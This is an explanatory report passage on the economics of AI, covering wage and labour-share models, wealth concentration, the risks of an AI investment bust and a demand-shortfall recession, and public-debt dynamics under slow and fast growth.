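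An earlier bet has the same odds on a more extreme event. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* sets out the terms agreed by the economist Bryan Caplan and Matthew Barnett. Barnett wins if gross world product exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043. Caplan staked $2,000 worth of shares in the S&P 500 index at July 2023 prices, and Barnett staked $500 worth. They used shares because Caplan thought $2,000 in cash would be trivial if Barnett won.

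Winnings matter less to someone a boom has made much richer, so people who expect fast growth should demand better odds than their beliefs alone would justify. Both bets also involve only a handful of people, who may enjoy the publicity or want to make a point. The 20 percent the bets imply is a rough dividing line between two camps, and planners shouldn't treat it as a market price.

### What interest rates imply

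Bond markets involve far more money. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so lenders should demand higher interest rates if they expect fast growth. The standard rule in growth theory is

*r* = *δ* + *θg*

where *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *δ* is how impatient people are, *g* is expected growth in spending per person, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With *δ* at 1 percent, *θ* at 1 and growth of 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent. Suppose instead that savers are sure of 2 percent growth for five years and 15 percent for the next five. Average growth is 8.5 percent, and a ten-year bond should pay about 9.5 percent after inflation. Long-term government bonds pay nowhere near that, so the people who hold them are not confident of a boom within ten years.

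Interest rates are much less useful for distinguishing small probabilities. On the same assumptions, a 20 percent chance of that boom raises the ten-year rate from 3 percent to about 4, and a 5 percent chance raises it by only about a quarter of a point. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can move rates that much. The rule also assumes that savers share in the growth. If most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, ordinary savers would have no reason to save less, and workers who feared losing their jobs would probably save more.

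## Who gains and who loses when growth is slow or fast

Most households live mainly on wages, while most income from capital goes to a small minority. AI can therefore grow the economy and still leave many people poorer, even when growth is slow.

### So-so automation

A firm will replace workers with a machine even if the machine is only slightly cheaper. Suppose a company pays its staff $100 to answer a batch of customer queries, and an AI system can do the job for $95. The staff lose $100 in pay, the system's suppliers receive $95, and the economy gains $5. Economists call this so-so automation. If the system costs $40, the staff still lose $100, but the economy gains $60, and some of that gain creates demand for other people's work.

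Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain the difference by writing total pay as output multiplied by the labour share. Automation always lowers the labour share, because capital takes over tasks that people did. It also raises output, which increases demand for the tasks people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry more about mediocre automation than the "brilliant" kind, because total pay can fall if the rise in output is small. This is most likely when the replaced workers were low-paid and the machine is only a little better.

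They also find that growth in total US pay slowed sharply over the three decades before their study and almost stopped in the last two. They attribute this to faster automation, fewer new tasks for people and weak productivity growth. The evidence is indirect, because they infer automation from falls in the labour share that changes in prices can't explain. Those falls could have other causes, but they find that their estimates agree with separate measures of automation across industries.

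The Anthropic Institute model of Korinek and colleagues shows how large the savings must be for workers to benefit. Workers and owners of capital split the productivity gain:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the rental rate of capital ≈ productivity gain

In the substantial scenario, the gain is 0.032. Of this, 0.018 goes to capital through a 4.5 percent rise in the rental rate, and the remaining 0.014 raises wages by about 2 percent, in an economy that is 8.3 percent larger. If the rental rate rises enough, more than the whole gain goes to capital, and wages fall.

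How far the rental rate rises depends on how easily the economy can add capital. For the average wage to rise, the capital stock must grow, for each 1 percent rise in the rental rate, by more than about

[0.4 − *σ* + *ψ* × ((1 − *ρ*)/*a* − (1 − *σ*))] / 0.6 percent

The symbols are the model's usual ones: *σ* for how readily buyers switch between tasks, *ψ* for the automated share, *ρ* for new tasks and *a* for the gain per task. With the substantial scenario's values for everything except the gain, the formula gives:

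| AI cuts the cost of a task by | Capital growth needed for wages to rise |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 22% | 3.0% |
| 36% | 1.3% |
| 55% | 0.4% |

Korinek and colleagues assume capital growth of 3 percent, so the average wage falls if AI saves less than about 22 percent per task. With the extreme scenario's automated share and no new tasks, the cut-off is about 32 percent. The 27 percent saving that Acemoglu took from early experiments would therefore lower the average wage only in the second case.

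The amount of work AI does isn't in the formula. It affects how much wages change, but not whether they rise or fall.

### The race between automation and capital

If capital has time to adjust fully, its rental rate returns to normal and workers receive the whole productivity gain. This holds only while some tasks still need people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) analyzes what happens as those tasks run out.

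In their model, machines can do a share Φ of all tasks, and only people can do the rest. The economy has *K* units of capital and *L* of labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. Workers earn more than machines as long as

*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ)

People are scarce as long as machines are more plentiful in the tasks they do than people are in the remaining tasks. If the economy has ten units of capital per unit of labour, people remain scarce until machines can do 91 percent of tasks. After that, some people have to do the same tasks as machines, for the same pay.

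Wages can peak just before they collapse. In one example with this much capital, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 percent.

Investment moves the threshold further away, and automation brings the economy closer to it. Let *x* be the percentage of the remaining human-only tasks that machines take over each year, and *G* the long-run growth rate of capital. Then:

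- If *x* is below (1 − *σ*)*G*, wages grow at *x*/(1 − *σ*) a year, so faster automation is good for workers.
- If *x* is between (1 − *σ*)*G* and *G*, wages grow at (*G* − *x*)/*σ* a year, so faster automation slows wage growth.
- If *x* is above *G*, capital can't keep up, and wages fall to what a machine earns for the same work.

Korinek and Suh set *G* to 18 percent and *σ* to 0.5. Wages then grow by 2 percent a year if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks, by 18 percent if they take over 9 percent, and not at all if they take over 18 percent or more.

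These speed limits are probably too high. They imply that households eventually save 56 percent of output, about three times the share that the US normally invests. If households saved 30 percent, capital would grow by only 5 percent a year in the long run. Wages would then grow fastest if machines took over 2.5 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and would stop growing if machines took over 5 percent.

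Once machines can do every task, the wage equals the return on capital, however much people save. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages end up almost two thirds below their starting level and stay there, while output grows by 18 percent a year. Wages collapse before full automation in their 20-year path to AGI, and after about three years in the five-year path. In another scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages also collapse in this case, but start to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has built up to make labor scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) states more generally that wages may decline even without full automation.

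In one extension of the model, AI also speeds up research, which raises the productivity of both people and machines. An economy with explosive technical progress could therefore pay workers better than one that only automates. In another extension, fixed resources such as land or minerals earn a tenth of income, and wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, because limited resources hold back the growth of capital. Workers would therefore lose if resource limits kept growth slow while automation continued.

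Korinek and Suh assume that the household supplying the labour also owns all the capital, so a wage collapse shifts its income from wages to returns on capital. In reality, many people own almost no capital. Korinek and Suh also find that wages would keep growing even when machines could do everything, if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs" for people.

### Income in 2030 under the Anthropic Institute scenarios

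Korinek and colleagues' 2026 model covers a shorter period in which AI never takes over manual work, so wages don't collapse across the economy. Income still shifts heavily towards capital. In the substantial scenario, the labour share falls by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

They also describe a mixed case in which AI is as capable, widely used and good at saving costs as in the substantial scenario, but more disruptive. AI fully automates 90 percent of the work it is used for, no new tasks appear, and displaced workers struggle to change occupation. Capital is also scarce, with its supply growing by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental rate.

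| Compared with no AI, in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +7.2% |
| Labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% | −7% |
| Capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% | +29% |
| Total pay of cognitive workers | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% | −16% |
| Transfer that would restore cognitive pay, as a share of no-AI GDP | 0.1% | 1.7% | 11.6% | 6.0% |
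| The same transfer as a share of the GDP gain | 7% | 21% | 36% | 84% |

The transfer rows and the mixed case's income changes are calculated from the published figures. In the mixed case, labour income is about 7 percent lower than it would have been without AI, a loss equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP.

In the extreme scenario, almost all of the gain goes to owners of capital. Among workers, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower and wages elsewhere are 33.6 percent higher. Electricians and care workers do very well. A transfer of about 9 percent of that scenario's larger GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level and leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off.

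In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers would earn 42 percent less than without AI if pay adjusted at once. If it adjusted very slowly, their pay would hold up, but 24 percent of them would be unemployed.

### Does slow growth make compensation harder?

The three main scenarios suggest instead that the transfer takes a larger share of the gains as growth rises. In the modest scenario, protecting every cognitive worker would cost about 0.1% of GDP, so slow growth caused by limited AI does little harm and needs little compensation.

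Growth is moderate in the mixed case, with GDP ending up 7.2 percent above its no-AI level in about three and a half years. That is only about a point below GDP in the substantial scenario, yet protecting cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gains in the mixed case and 21 percent in the other. A government couldn't tell from the growth rate alone which of these economies it was in.

In the model's approximate equations, gains and losses both rise in proportion to the amount of work AI does. If AI did 4 percent of the work in the mixed case instead of 12, under the same disruptive conditions, GDP would be about 2.4 percent higher, and protecting cognitive workers would still take most of that gain. It might take somewhat less than 84 percent, because firms could make a larger share of a smaller job reduction by not replacing people who leave. Growth would be nearly as low as in the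 modest scenario, but workers as a group would be worse off than without AI.

Scarce capital also slows growth and lowers wages. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.2 percent below its no-AI level if capital is very hard to add and 30.1 percent above it if capital is unlimited. Scarce capital also halves the GDP gain. Weak AI, by contrast, slows growth with little harm to workers.

Compensating the losers is harder under slow growth if displacement is large relative to the output gained. In the mixed case, full protection would leave the winners with only about 1 percent of GDP, so they would have a strong reason to resist. In the extreme case, the winners could easily afford the compensation, but the government would have to set up a transfer of unprecedented size within a few years.

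### Displaced workers and new ones

The table probably understates what displaced people lose. Displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less, according to the studies that Korinek and colleagues cite, and the losses fall mainly on those who change occupation. Their model leaves out these losses, so it assumes that a former accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage.

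Applying the 10 to 20 percent loss to the model's wages in non-cognitive occupations gives a rough estimate of what displaced office workers would earn. Those who find such jobs would earn 9 to 19 percent less than the no-AI wage in the modest scenario, 5 to 15 percent less in the substantial one, and 7 to 20 percent more in the extreme one. Slow growth displaces fewer people, but each of them may lose more, because wages elsewhere don't rise enough to make up for lost experience. The gain in the extreme scenario applies only to those who find work, and nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed in that scenario.

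Changing occupation is also uncommon. When unemployed sales and office workers find jobs, 28 percent move outside cognitive occupations, compared with 10 percent of managers and professionals.

Losses can also be concentrated in particular places. Chinese import competition did lasting damage to some US regions while giving consumers everywhere cheaper goods, and Korinek and colleagues cite it as evidence that compensation mostly doesn't happen on its own. Their model has no regions, so it can't show whether a town that depends on a large insurance office would recover. New jobs might appear somewhere else, and people with houses and families can't always follow them.

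AI may affect new entrants first, because a firm can stop hiring without laying anyone off. In normal times, about 0.63 percent of cognitive workers in the model move from a job into unemployment each month, or about 26 percent over three and a half years. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent, which firms could bring about by leaving only about one in seven of those jobs unfilled. Much of the harm would fall on people looking for their first job, while the overall unemployment rate would barely change.

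Whether this has begun is disputed. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted, despite rapid growth in AI use, and the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed. High interest rates, or excessive hiring a few years earlier, could also explain weak hiring of young people in those occupations. Comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times would give better evidence. If AI is the cause, entry-level hiring should fall after each firm adopts it, and most in the tasks that AI does without a person.

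Korinek and colleagues think the muted data could mean either that AI's effects will stay small or that the economy is at the start of a much larger change. Comparing the data with their own scenarios can't yet show which is right, because the scenarios hardly diverge before 2028.

### Who owns the wealth

The richest tenth of US households hold about 71 percent of the country's wealth. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect that share to reach 75 percent by 2050, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. If AI progress is rapid, they expect 75 percent by 2030 and 80 percent by 2050, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports. An 80 percent share would be the highest since 1939, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

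Those forecasts imply that the other 90 percent would gain almost no extra wealth from faster growth. Wladawsky-Berger calculates that 3.5 percent annual growth, the forecast for 2050 under rapid AI progress, would make the economy about 25 percent larger by then than 2.5 percent growth would. If wealth grows in line with GDP, the bottom 90 percent would own 20 percent of a total 1.25 times as large, which is the same amount as 25 percent of the smaller total. They would probably also rely more on that wealth, because the economists expect rapid progress to cut the share of adults who work or look for work from 62.6 to 55 percent by 2050. An ageing population accounts for some of that fall.

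The wealth forecast rests on judgement, and nobody can check it for decades. Wealth also includes houses and pensions, so the richest tenth's share of AI companies could be quite different from their share of all wealth.

With wealth distributed as it is now, most people might receive little of a boom through ownership. In the extreme scenario, extra capital income comes to about 33 percent of no-AI GDP. If households received it in proportion to their wealth, the wealthiest tenth would get about 23 of those 33 percentage points and everyone else would share the other 10.

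### Countries that own little AI capital

GDP includes profits that belong to foreigners, so a country can grow quickly while its residents gain much less.

In Korinek and colleagues' version of the extreme scenario with unlimited capital, GDP is 43.3 percent higher than without AI. The scenario resembles a small country that can borrow as much as it likes from abroad at an unchanged interest rate. Cheap foreign capital raises labour income by about 10 percent of no-AI GDP, and the other 33 points go to whoever supplied the capital. If the suppliers are all foreigners, residents keep about a quarter of the gain. That is still a large improvement, and workers do much better than they would if capital were scarce. But if AI raised interest rates everywhere, the country would pay more for capital and its workers would keep less.

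A country that rents AI over the internet could do worse. In the customer-service example, the staff lose $100 of pay, and if the AI company is foreign, the $95 fee leaves the country. Residents as a whole are $5 better off only if the staff quickly find other work at the same pay. Until they do, their government has to support them without being able to tax most of the income that replaced their wages.

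## How the AI economy could fall into recession

A recession is a broad fall in output and employment that lasts months or more. AI could cause a recession in two nearly opposite ways. In an investment bust, AI earns less than investors expected and they stop paying for data centres. In a demand shortfall, AI works well, but firms use it to replace workers faster than new spending makes up for the lost wages. Slow growth alone is not a recession. In Oxford Economics' Disappointment pathway, for example, the world economy still grows by about 2.2 percent a year.

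### How much the economy relies on AI spending

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that US spending on data centres and related infrastructure will pass $10 trillion over the seven years to 2032, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting. That averages about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, more than the country put into its railways, electricity grid or internet. An opinion column in The Korea Times puts the current build-out at $2.4 trillion. Neither figure is annual spending.

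Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If AI investment goes from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in a year and half of it is spent on imported equipment, it adds about half a percentage point to that year's growth. If it stays at 2 percent the next year, it adds almost nothing, even though construction continues at the same pace.

That is one reason forecasters expect a slowdown. In the Wall Street outlooks in The Business Times, US growth falls from 2.6 percent in 2026 to between 1.9 and 2.5 percent in 2027, as growth in AI investment passes its peak. The forecasters see a plunge in AI shares as a main risk, though JPMorgan's economists expect only "a benign moderation" in AI spending.

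AI's contribution to US growth is hard to measure. S&P Global (2025) found that information-processing equipment and software accounted for an unusually high share of growth in the first half of 2025, but that category includes much that is unrelated to AI, and the share is calculated without subtracting imports. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the US economy to grow 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, and thinks the large import content of AI investment will offset its boost to growth, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*.

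Companies are borrowing more to pay for the AI boom. The hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, issue 10 percent of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 percent in 2024, according to The Business Times (*IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*). AI companies also finance one another. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) count 14 such deals since 2023 in the IMF article *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. The deals involve about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promises of future revenue.

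Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which promises to buy $15 billion of computing in return. The cloud company uses that promise to borrow money for a data centre. If the developer can't find enough customers, the cloud company loses both much of its investment and the expected revenue, and its lenders are left with a half-used data centre.

### From disappointing profits to a recession

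An investment bust would probably spread like this:

1. AI developers earn less than investors expected, so investors lower their estimates of future profits.
2. AI share prices fall. People who bought shares with borrowed money have to sell, which pushes prices down further.
3. Cloud companies and developers cancel data-centre orders, because they expect fewer customers and find it harder to raise money. Builders and equipment makers lay off staff.
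4. Lenders take losses on AI debt and lend less to other firms too.
5. Households that own shares feel poorer and spend less, so shops, restaurants and airlines lose sales.

The last step matters because the top fifth of US earners account for 47 to 65 percent of consumer spending, according to estimates that Chen (2026) cites in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*.

The lending step could affect firms that have little to do with AI. Vamvakidis and Wu point out that direct-lending funds, which lend to companies in place of banks, have promised many borrowers cash on demand. In a crisis, borrowers would ask for the money when the funds were short of it.

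A bust could happen even if AI is useful. The IMF sees "growing evidence" that AI may not need as much investment as companies plan. Cheaper AI would help its users but hurt the owners of expensive data centres. Rising bond yields also lower the present value of expected AI profits, most of which are years away. The IMF also lists cyberattacks and incidents involving advanced AI models as possible triggers, according to ANI's *AI Boom Could Trigger Sharp Equity Market Correction* (2026).

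This happened on a small scale in October 2026. 凤凰网 reported that worries about borrowing costs and AI developers' profits pushed down chip shares and the bonds of data-centre companies such as CoreWeave, and that two Australian data-centre firms postponed their stock-market listings. The year-end outlooks still forecast steady growth.

### What halving AI investment would do

Suppose AI investment equals 2 percent of GDP and falls by half, so that companies spend 1 percent of GDP less. Part of that would have bought imports, and that part doesn't reduce US output. The rest spreads, because laid-off builders spend less in their turn. Economists measure the spread with a multiplier, the total fall in output for each dollar of domestic spending lost:

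fall in GDP = cut in spending × (1 − import share) × multiplier

| Import share | Multiplier 1.0 | Multiplier 1.5 | Multiplier 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7% | 1.05% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.75% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 0.3% | 0.45% | 0.6% |

The import shares and multipliers are assumptions chosen to cover a plausible range. In the middle case, GDP ends up 0.75 percent lower. If that happens within a year, an economy that would have grown 2.2 percent grows about 1.4 percent instead, which is slow but not a recession. The loss is larger when measured against a forecast that assumed AI investment would rise. If forecasters expected it to reach 2.2 percent of GDP and it fell to 1 percent, GDP would be 0.9 percent below their forecast.

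A fall in household wealth could do more damage than the cancelled data centres. Suppose the stock market is worth twice GDP and falls by 15 percent, which wipes out wealth equal to 30 percent of GDP. If people spend 3 cents less for each dollar they lose, household spending falls by 0.9 percent of GDP. If a tenth of that spending would have gone to imports and the multiplier is 1.5, output falls by 1.2 percent. Together with the cancelled data centres, the loss is about 2 percent, enough to stop growth for a year.

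The IMF's simulation gives a similar figure. In its scenario, disappointment over AI's profits or productivity gains leaves US output 1.8 percent lower by 2028 and world output 1.1 percent lower, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). The US loss equals about nine months of growth at 2.3 percent a year. If it were spread over two years, the economy would still grow about 1.4 percent a year, but if it came within six months, output would shrink. The speed of the bust therefore matters about as much as its size, and a stock-market crash would be much faster than a gradual cut in building plans.

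The GDP loss in the first calculation would be larger with Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of 3.6 percent of GDP for investment. Halving that investment would lower GDP by about 1.35 percent under the middle assumptions, not counting any effect on household wealth.

Imports cushion the US economy by passing the loss to other countries. The US and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier, and the country could suffer a deeper downturn than the US, even though the disappointed investors were mostly American.

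### Official warnings

The IMF has been warning about AI shares for more than a year. Its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) described markets as complacent and the prices of risky assets as well above its valuation models' estimates. According to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving up financial stability risks*, the IMF warned in April 2026 that a long war in the Middle East could slow AI investment and that tighter funding could strain AI borrowers. By October 2026, the IMF was simulating a crash.

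The IMF doesn't say how likely the crash is. Its baseline forecast assumes only that the boom in AI demand will moderate. Petya Koeva Brooks, a senior IMF economist, thinks even the crash scenario probably wouldn't cause a global recession, though individual countries could still have one. 凤凰网 reports that world growth could be up to 1.3 percentage points lower in 2028, which is hard to reconcile with a total loss of only 1.1 percent of output by then. The reports may use different measures, so the size of the world loss is only roughly known.

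Banks look fairly safe. Most kept enough capital when the IMF tested them against a downturn set off by an AI slowdown and fragile bond markets, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. But banks holding 22 percent of the world's banking assets were too weak in the test, up from 18 percent the year before. Because the test combined the two shocks, it doesn't isolate the damage an AI bust would do by itself.

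Central bankers sound more worried about the transition to an AI economy than about its long-run effects. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to expand what the economy can produce, possibly with setbacks along the way. Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada says the transition could be disruptive.

None of these bodies can predict when a crash would come. In a World Economic Forum survey early in 2026, 52 percent of chief economists expected US AI shares to fall within a year, as TRENDS MENA reported. In December, some Wall Street forecasters still expected stock-market gains to support spending in 2027.

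### The dot-com bust, and why an AI bust could be mild

Investors put large sums into internet and telecoms companies in the late 1990s, and share prices collapsed from 2000. That boom was similar in scale to the current AI boom, relative to the economy. IT investment recently reached its highest share of US output since 2001, according to IMF economists in The Nightly's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists*.

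The recession that followed in 2001 was mild. Chen compares falls from peak to trough in past US recessions:

| Recession | Consumer spending | GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-com bust, 2001 | −0.3% | +0.2% |
| Financial crisis, 2007–09 | −5.0% | −4.0% |

Economists count 2001 as a recession because jobs and industrial production fell, but output barely changed. The 2008 recession was deeper largely because the losses fell on banks and on households with mortgages, whereas in 2001 they fell heavily on shareholders, who could absorb them without going bankrupt.

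An AI bust today would be somewhere between the two. The largest cloud companies entered the boom with plenty of cash, as Moody's credit officer Atsi Sheth points out, and they have profitable businesses besides AI, whereas many dot-com firms had no profits. But debt is growing quickly, and smaller companies that rent out computing power, and funds that lend to them, have far fewer resources to absorb losses. Wealthy households' spending also depends heavily on share prices. A crash that hit only shareholders, as in 2001, would do more economic damage today if shareholders now account for a larger share of consumer spending.

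A bust would leave useful infrastructure behind. The optical fibre that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s later gave people cheap internet access. Data-centre buildings and grid connections last for decades, but chips don't, so less would remain usable than the amount spent suggests. For a few years, though, computing would be cheap, and firms that had found AI too expensive could start using it. Investment could therefore collapse while AI adoption sped up.

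Central banks can also respond to an AI bust by cutting interest rates, and Bank of America's economists expect the Federal Reserve to do so. The Fed isn't starting from an easy position, since most Wall Street economists expect it to raise rates two or three times by the spring of 2027. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF doesn't expect US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to return to 2 percent until mid-2028. But a bust would itself lower inflation by reducing demand. With mortgage rates near 7 percent, rate cuts could do a lot for house building, though they would do little for data centres for which there is too little demand. Governments have less room to help than in past crises because their debts are larger.

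### When AI works but sales fall

In a demand shortfall, a recession can start even though AI companies earn all the money they hoped for. A firm that replaces staff with AI saves money, but its former staff then have less to spend at other firms. When those firms' sales fall, they look for savings too, and may replace more of their own staff. These decisions make sense for each firm but together shrink the market.

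Chen, a researcher in electrical and computer engineering at New York University, turned this loop into a model. He calls it a stress test rather than a forecast. In the model, people spend 85 cents of each dollar of labour income and 15 cents of each dollar of capital income. So every dollar that moves from wages to profits cuts spending by 70 cents. The labour share of income changes each year by

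−(*d* × *f*) − (*β* × *π*) + *ρ*

The first term is the work that firms hand to AI directly, where *d* is diffusion and *f* rises with AI's capability. The second is the extra automation that weak sales cause, where *π* is how far sales fall short of firms' expectations and *β* is how strongly firms respond. The last term, *ρ*, is the rate at which new tasks for people appear.

The model has three possible outcomes. If new tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones, the labour share doesn't fall. If AI is faster but the feedback is weak, the labour share falls to a lower level and stays there. If AI improves faster than a certain threshold, the feedback takes over and the labour share heads towards zero unless the government steps in. Chen gives the threshold as

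*g** = *f′* × (1 − *βc*)/(*βc*) × (1 + *ρ*/(*d* × *f′*))

where *g** is the yearly growth of AI capability, *c* is the 0.85 that people spend from each dollar of labour income, and *f′* measures how much extra substitution each gain in capability brings. With Chen's values (*β* of 0.30 and *f′* of 0.15) and no new tasks, the threshold is 0.15 × 0.745/0.255, or about 44 percent a year. Chen's baseline rate of new tasks raises it only to about 45 percent.

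The formula isn't a reliable guide to when a crisis would begin. Chen's simulations use capability growth of 5, 20 and 40 percent a year and treat 40 percent as explosive, although it falls below the threshold. The threshold also depends heavily on *β*, which Chen chose to match past episodes of rapid automation. If *β* were 0.5, the threshold would drop to about 20 percent. The formula also gets the effect of *f′* backwards. A higher *f′* raises the threshold, but runaway displacement should be easier to reach if firms replace workers more readily as AI improves. No benchmark measures capability in the model's units, so nobody could check whether the economy had crossed the threshold.

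The simpler claim, that moving income from workers to owners weakens demand, is sounder, but it depends on how much owners spend. Chen assumes they spend 15 cents of each dollar of capital income, though he notes that published estimates are 30 to 40 cents. He chose the lower figure partly because the two rates in his equation must add up to one, and he acknowledges that it makes the feedback stronger.

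In the mixed scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the most disruptive of their moderate-growth cases, AI is disruptive and capital is scarce. Labour income falls by 4.3 percent of GDP, and capital income rises by about 11.5 percent. The effect on household spending depends on how much of the added capital income households spend. At 15 cents per dollar, household spending falls by about 1.9 percent of GDP. At 30 cents it falls by 0.2 percent, and at 40 cents it rises by 0.9 percent.

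Steady household spending isn't enough in that case, because the economy can produce 7.2 percent more and somebody has to buy the extra output. Profits that owners save still get spent if the owners, or the people they lend to, invest them in data centres, factories or houses. Demand therefore falls short only if investment is weak and wages are falling. While companies are building data centres at today's pace, the construction uses up much of the savings.

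Lower interest rates encourage that investment. Rate cuts don't raise the labour share or create new tasks, so Chen argues that they can't solve the problem. But they can prevent a recession without doing either if they raise total spending enough to buy what firms can produce, though rates may reach zero first. Lower prices could also help, because if firms pass their savings on to customers, a worker's pay buys more even if it doesn't rise. Chen accepts this, and also that enough new tasks may appear.

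Chen ran the model 2,000 times with different inputs. The middle result is harmless, but about 14 percent of runs end with demand more than 30 percent short, which Chen classes as a crisis. The 14 percent figure depends on the range of inputs Chen chose. In the 20 percent scenario, consumer spending falls by 5 to 12 percent over ten years if the government does nothing. Chen compares this with the 5 percent fall of 2007–09, but that fall took eighteen months, and a similar loss over a decade would give people and governments far more time to adjust.

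Debt could make the downturn sharper. Chen estimates that a borrower with a good credit record and an income 1.5 times their loan payments has a 2 percent chance of defaulting in a year. If AI permanently cuts that income by 20 percent, the chance rises to 18 percent, and a 30 percent cut raises it to 40 percent. Lenders thought these loans were safe because office workers had steady pay. A wider crisis would also require many such borrowers to lose income at once and be unable to refinance.

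### Telling the two apart

Both kinds of recession would bring falling share prices and rising unemployment, and in both the wealthy would spend less. Other evidence would separate them:

| Evidence | Investment bust | Demand shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue | Below plan | Strong |
| Productivity of firms that use AI | Little changed | Rising quickly |
| First layoffs | Data-centre builders, chip suppliers, AI firms | Office staff in many industries |
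| Labour share | Steady or rising, because profits fall first | Falling |
| First loans in trouble | Loans to data-centre companies | Mortgages of well-paid workers |

AI companies' revenue is probably the most useful indicator, because companies report it every quarter and it should rise if AI is succeeding and fall if it is not. Software firms' share prices are much less useful, because they could fall either if investors lose faith in AI or if AI becomes good enough to replace the software.

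Evidence of a demand shortfall is weak so far. Chen finds that wages grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI between 2019 and 2023. But wages in those occupations were already growing more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI, and the extra slowdown afterwards is too small to distinguish from chance. Chen suggests checking again in 2028. If wages in exposed jobs have kept up with the average by then, the displacement part of the theory would look wrong.

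Goldman Sachs doesn't expect AI to start displacing workers faster until at least 2028, so a recession caused by AI in 2027 would more likely be an investment bust than a demand shortfall. The bust could still turn into a demand shortfall, because firms that had lost sales would want to cut their wage bills, and the bust would have made AI cheaper.

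## Which economic policies are workable under slow and fast growth

A policy to help people whom AI leaves worse off may work at one growth rate and fail at another. To be workable, it must address the harm people are suffering, and the government must be able to pay for it, get it through the legislature and have it running before the damage is done. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, the harm is slight in the modest case, workers as a group lose income in the mixed case, and owners of capital take almost all the gain in the extreme case.

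### Growth and the public debt

Whether a government can afford its debt depends on the size of the economy, so economists track debt as a share of GDP:

next year's debt = this year's debt × (1 + interest rate)/(1 + growth rate) + primary deficit

The primary deficit is the government's deficit excluding interest payments, also as a share of GDP. The interest and growth rates must either both be adjusted for inflation or both be unadjusted.

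Suppose debt is 100 percent of GDP, the interest rate is 4 percent and the primary deficit is zero. If the economy grows 2 percent a year, debt rises to 102 percent of GDP after one year and 121 percent after ten. If it grows 5 percent a year, debt falls to 99 percent after one year and 91 percent after ten. To hold debt at 100 percent, the government needs a primary surplus of about 2 percent of GDP under slow growth, but can run a primary deficit of about 1 percent under fast growth.

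US debt reached 100 percent of GDP in April 2026, and interest costs $88 billion a month, according to Fortune (2026). That interest is about 3.5 percent of GDP, so with a total deficit of roughly 6 percent, the primary deficit is about 2.5 percent. If that primary deficit continued and the interest rate were 4 percent, debt would rise even with fast growth. After ten years it would be 149 percent of GDP at 2 percent growth and 115 percent at 5 percent.

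Faster growth may also raise interest rates, because people who expect to be richer save less while companies building data centres and power plants need to borrow more. If interest rates rose from 4 to 7 percent as growth rose from 2 to 5 percent, debt would again reach 102 percent of GDP after a year, and the faster growth would not have reduced the burden of existing debt. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects rates to rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does, as Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) report in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* Interest costs would rise gradually, because existing debt keeps its old rate until the government refinances it. Foreign savings could hold rates down.

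Dynan and colleagues start from the CBO's projection that federal debt will reach 175 percent of GDP in 2056. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to business TFP growth, debt that year would be 39 points lower. Higher revenue accounts for only 2 of those points, while about 30 come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, partly because pensions already being paid rise with prices, not wages. To get those savings, Congress would have to let pensions and public services fall behind the rest of the economy for thirty years, but in the past it has kept much of its spending roughly stable as a share of GDP.

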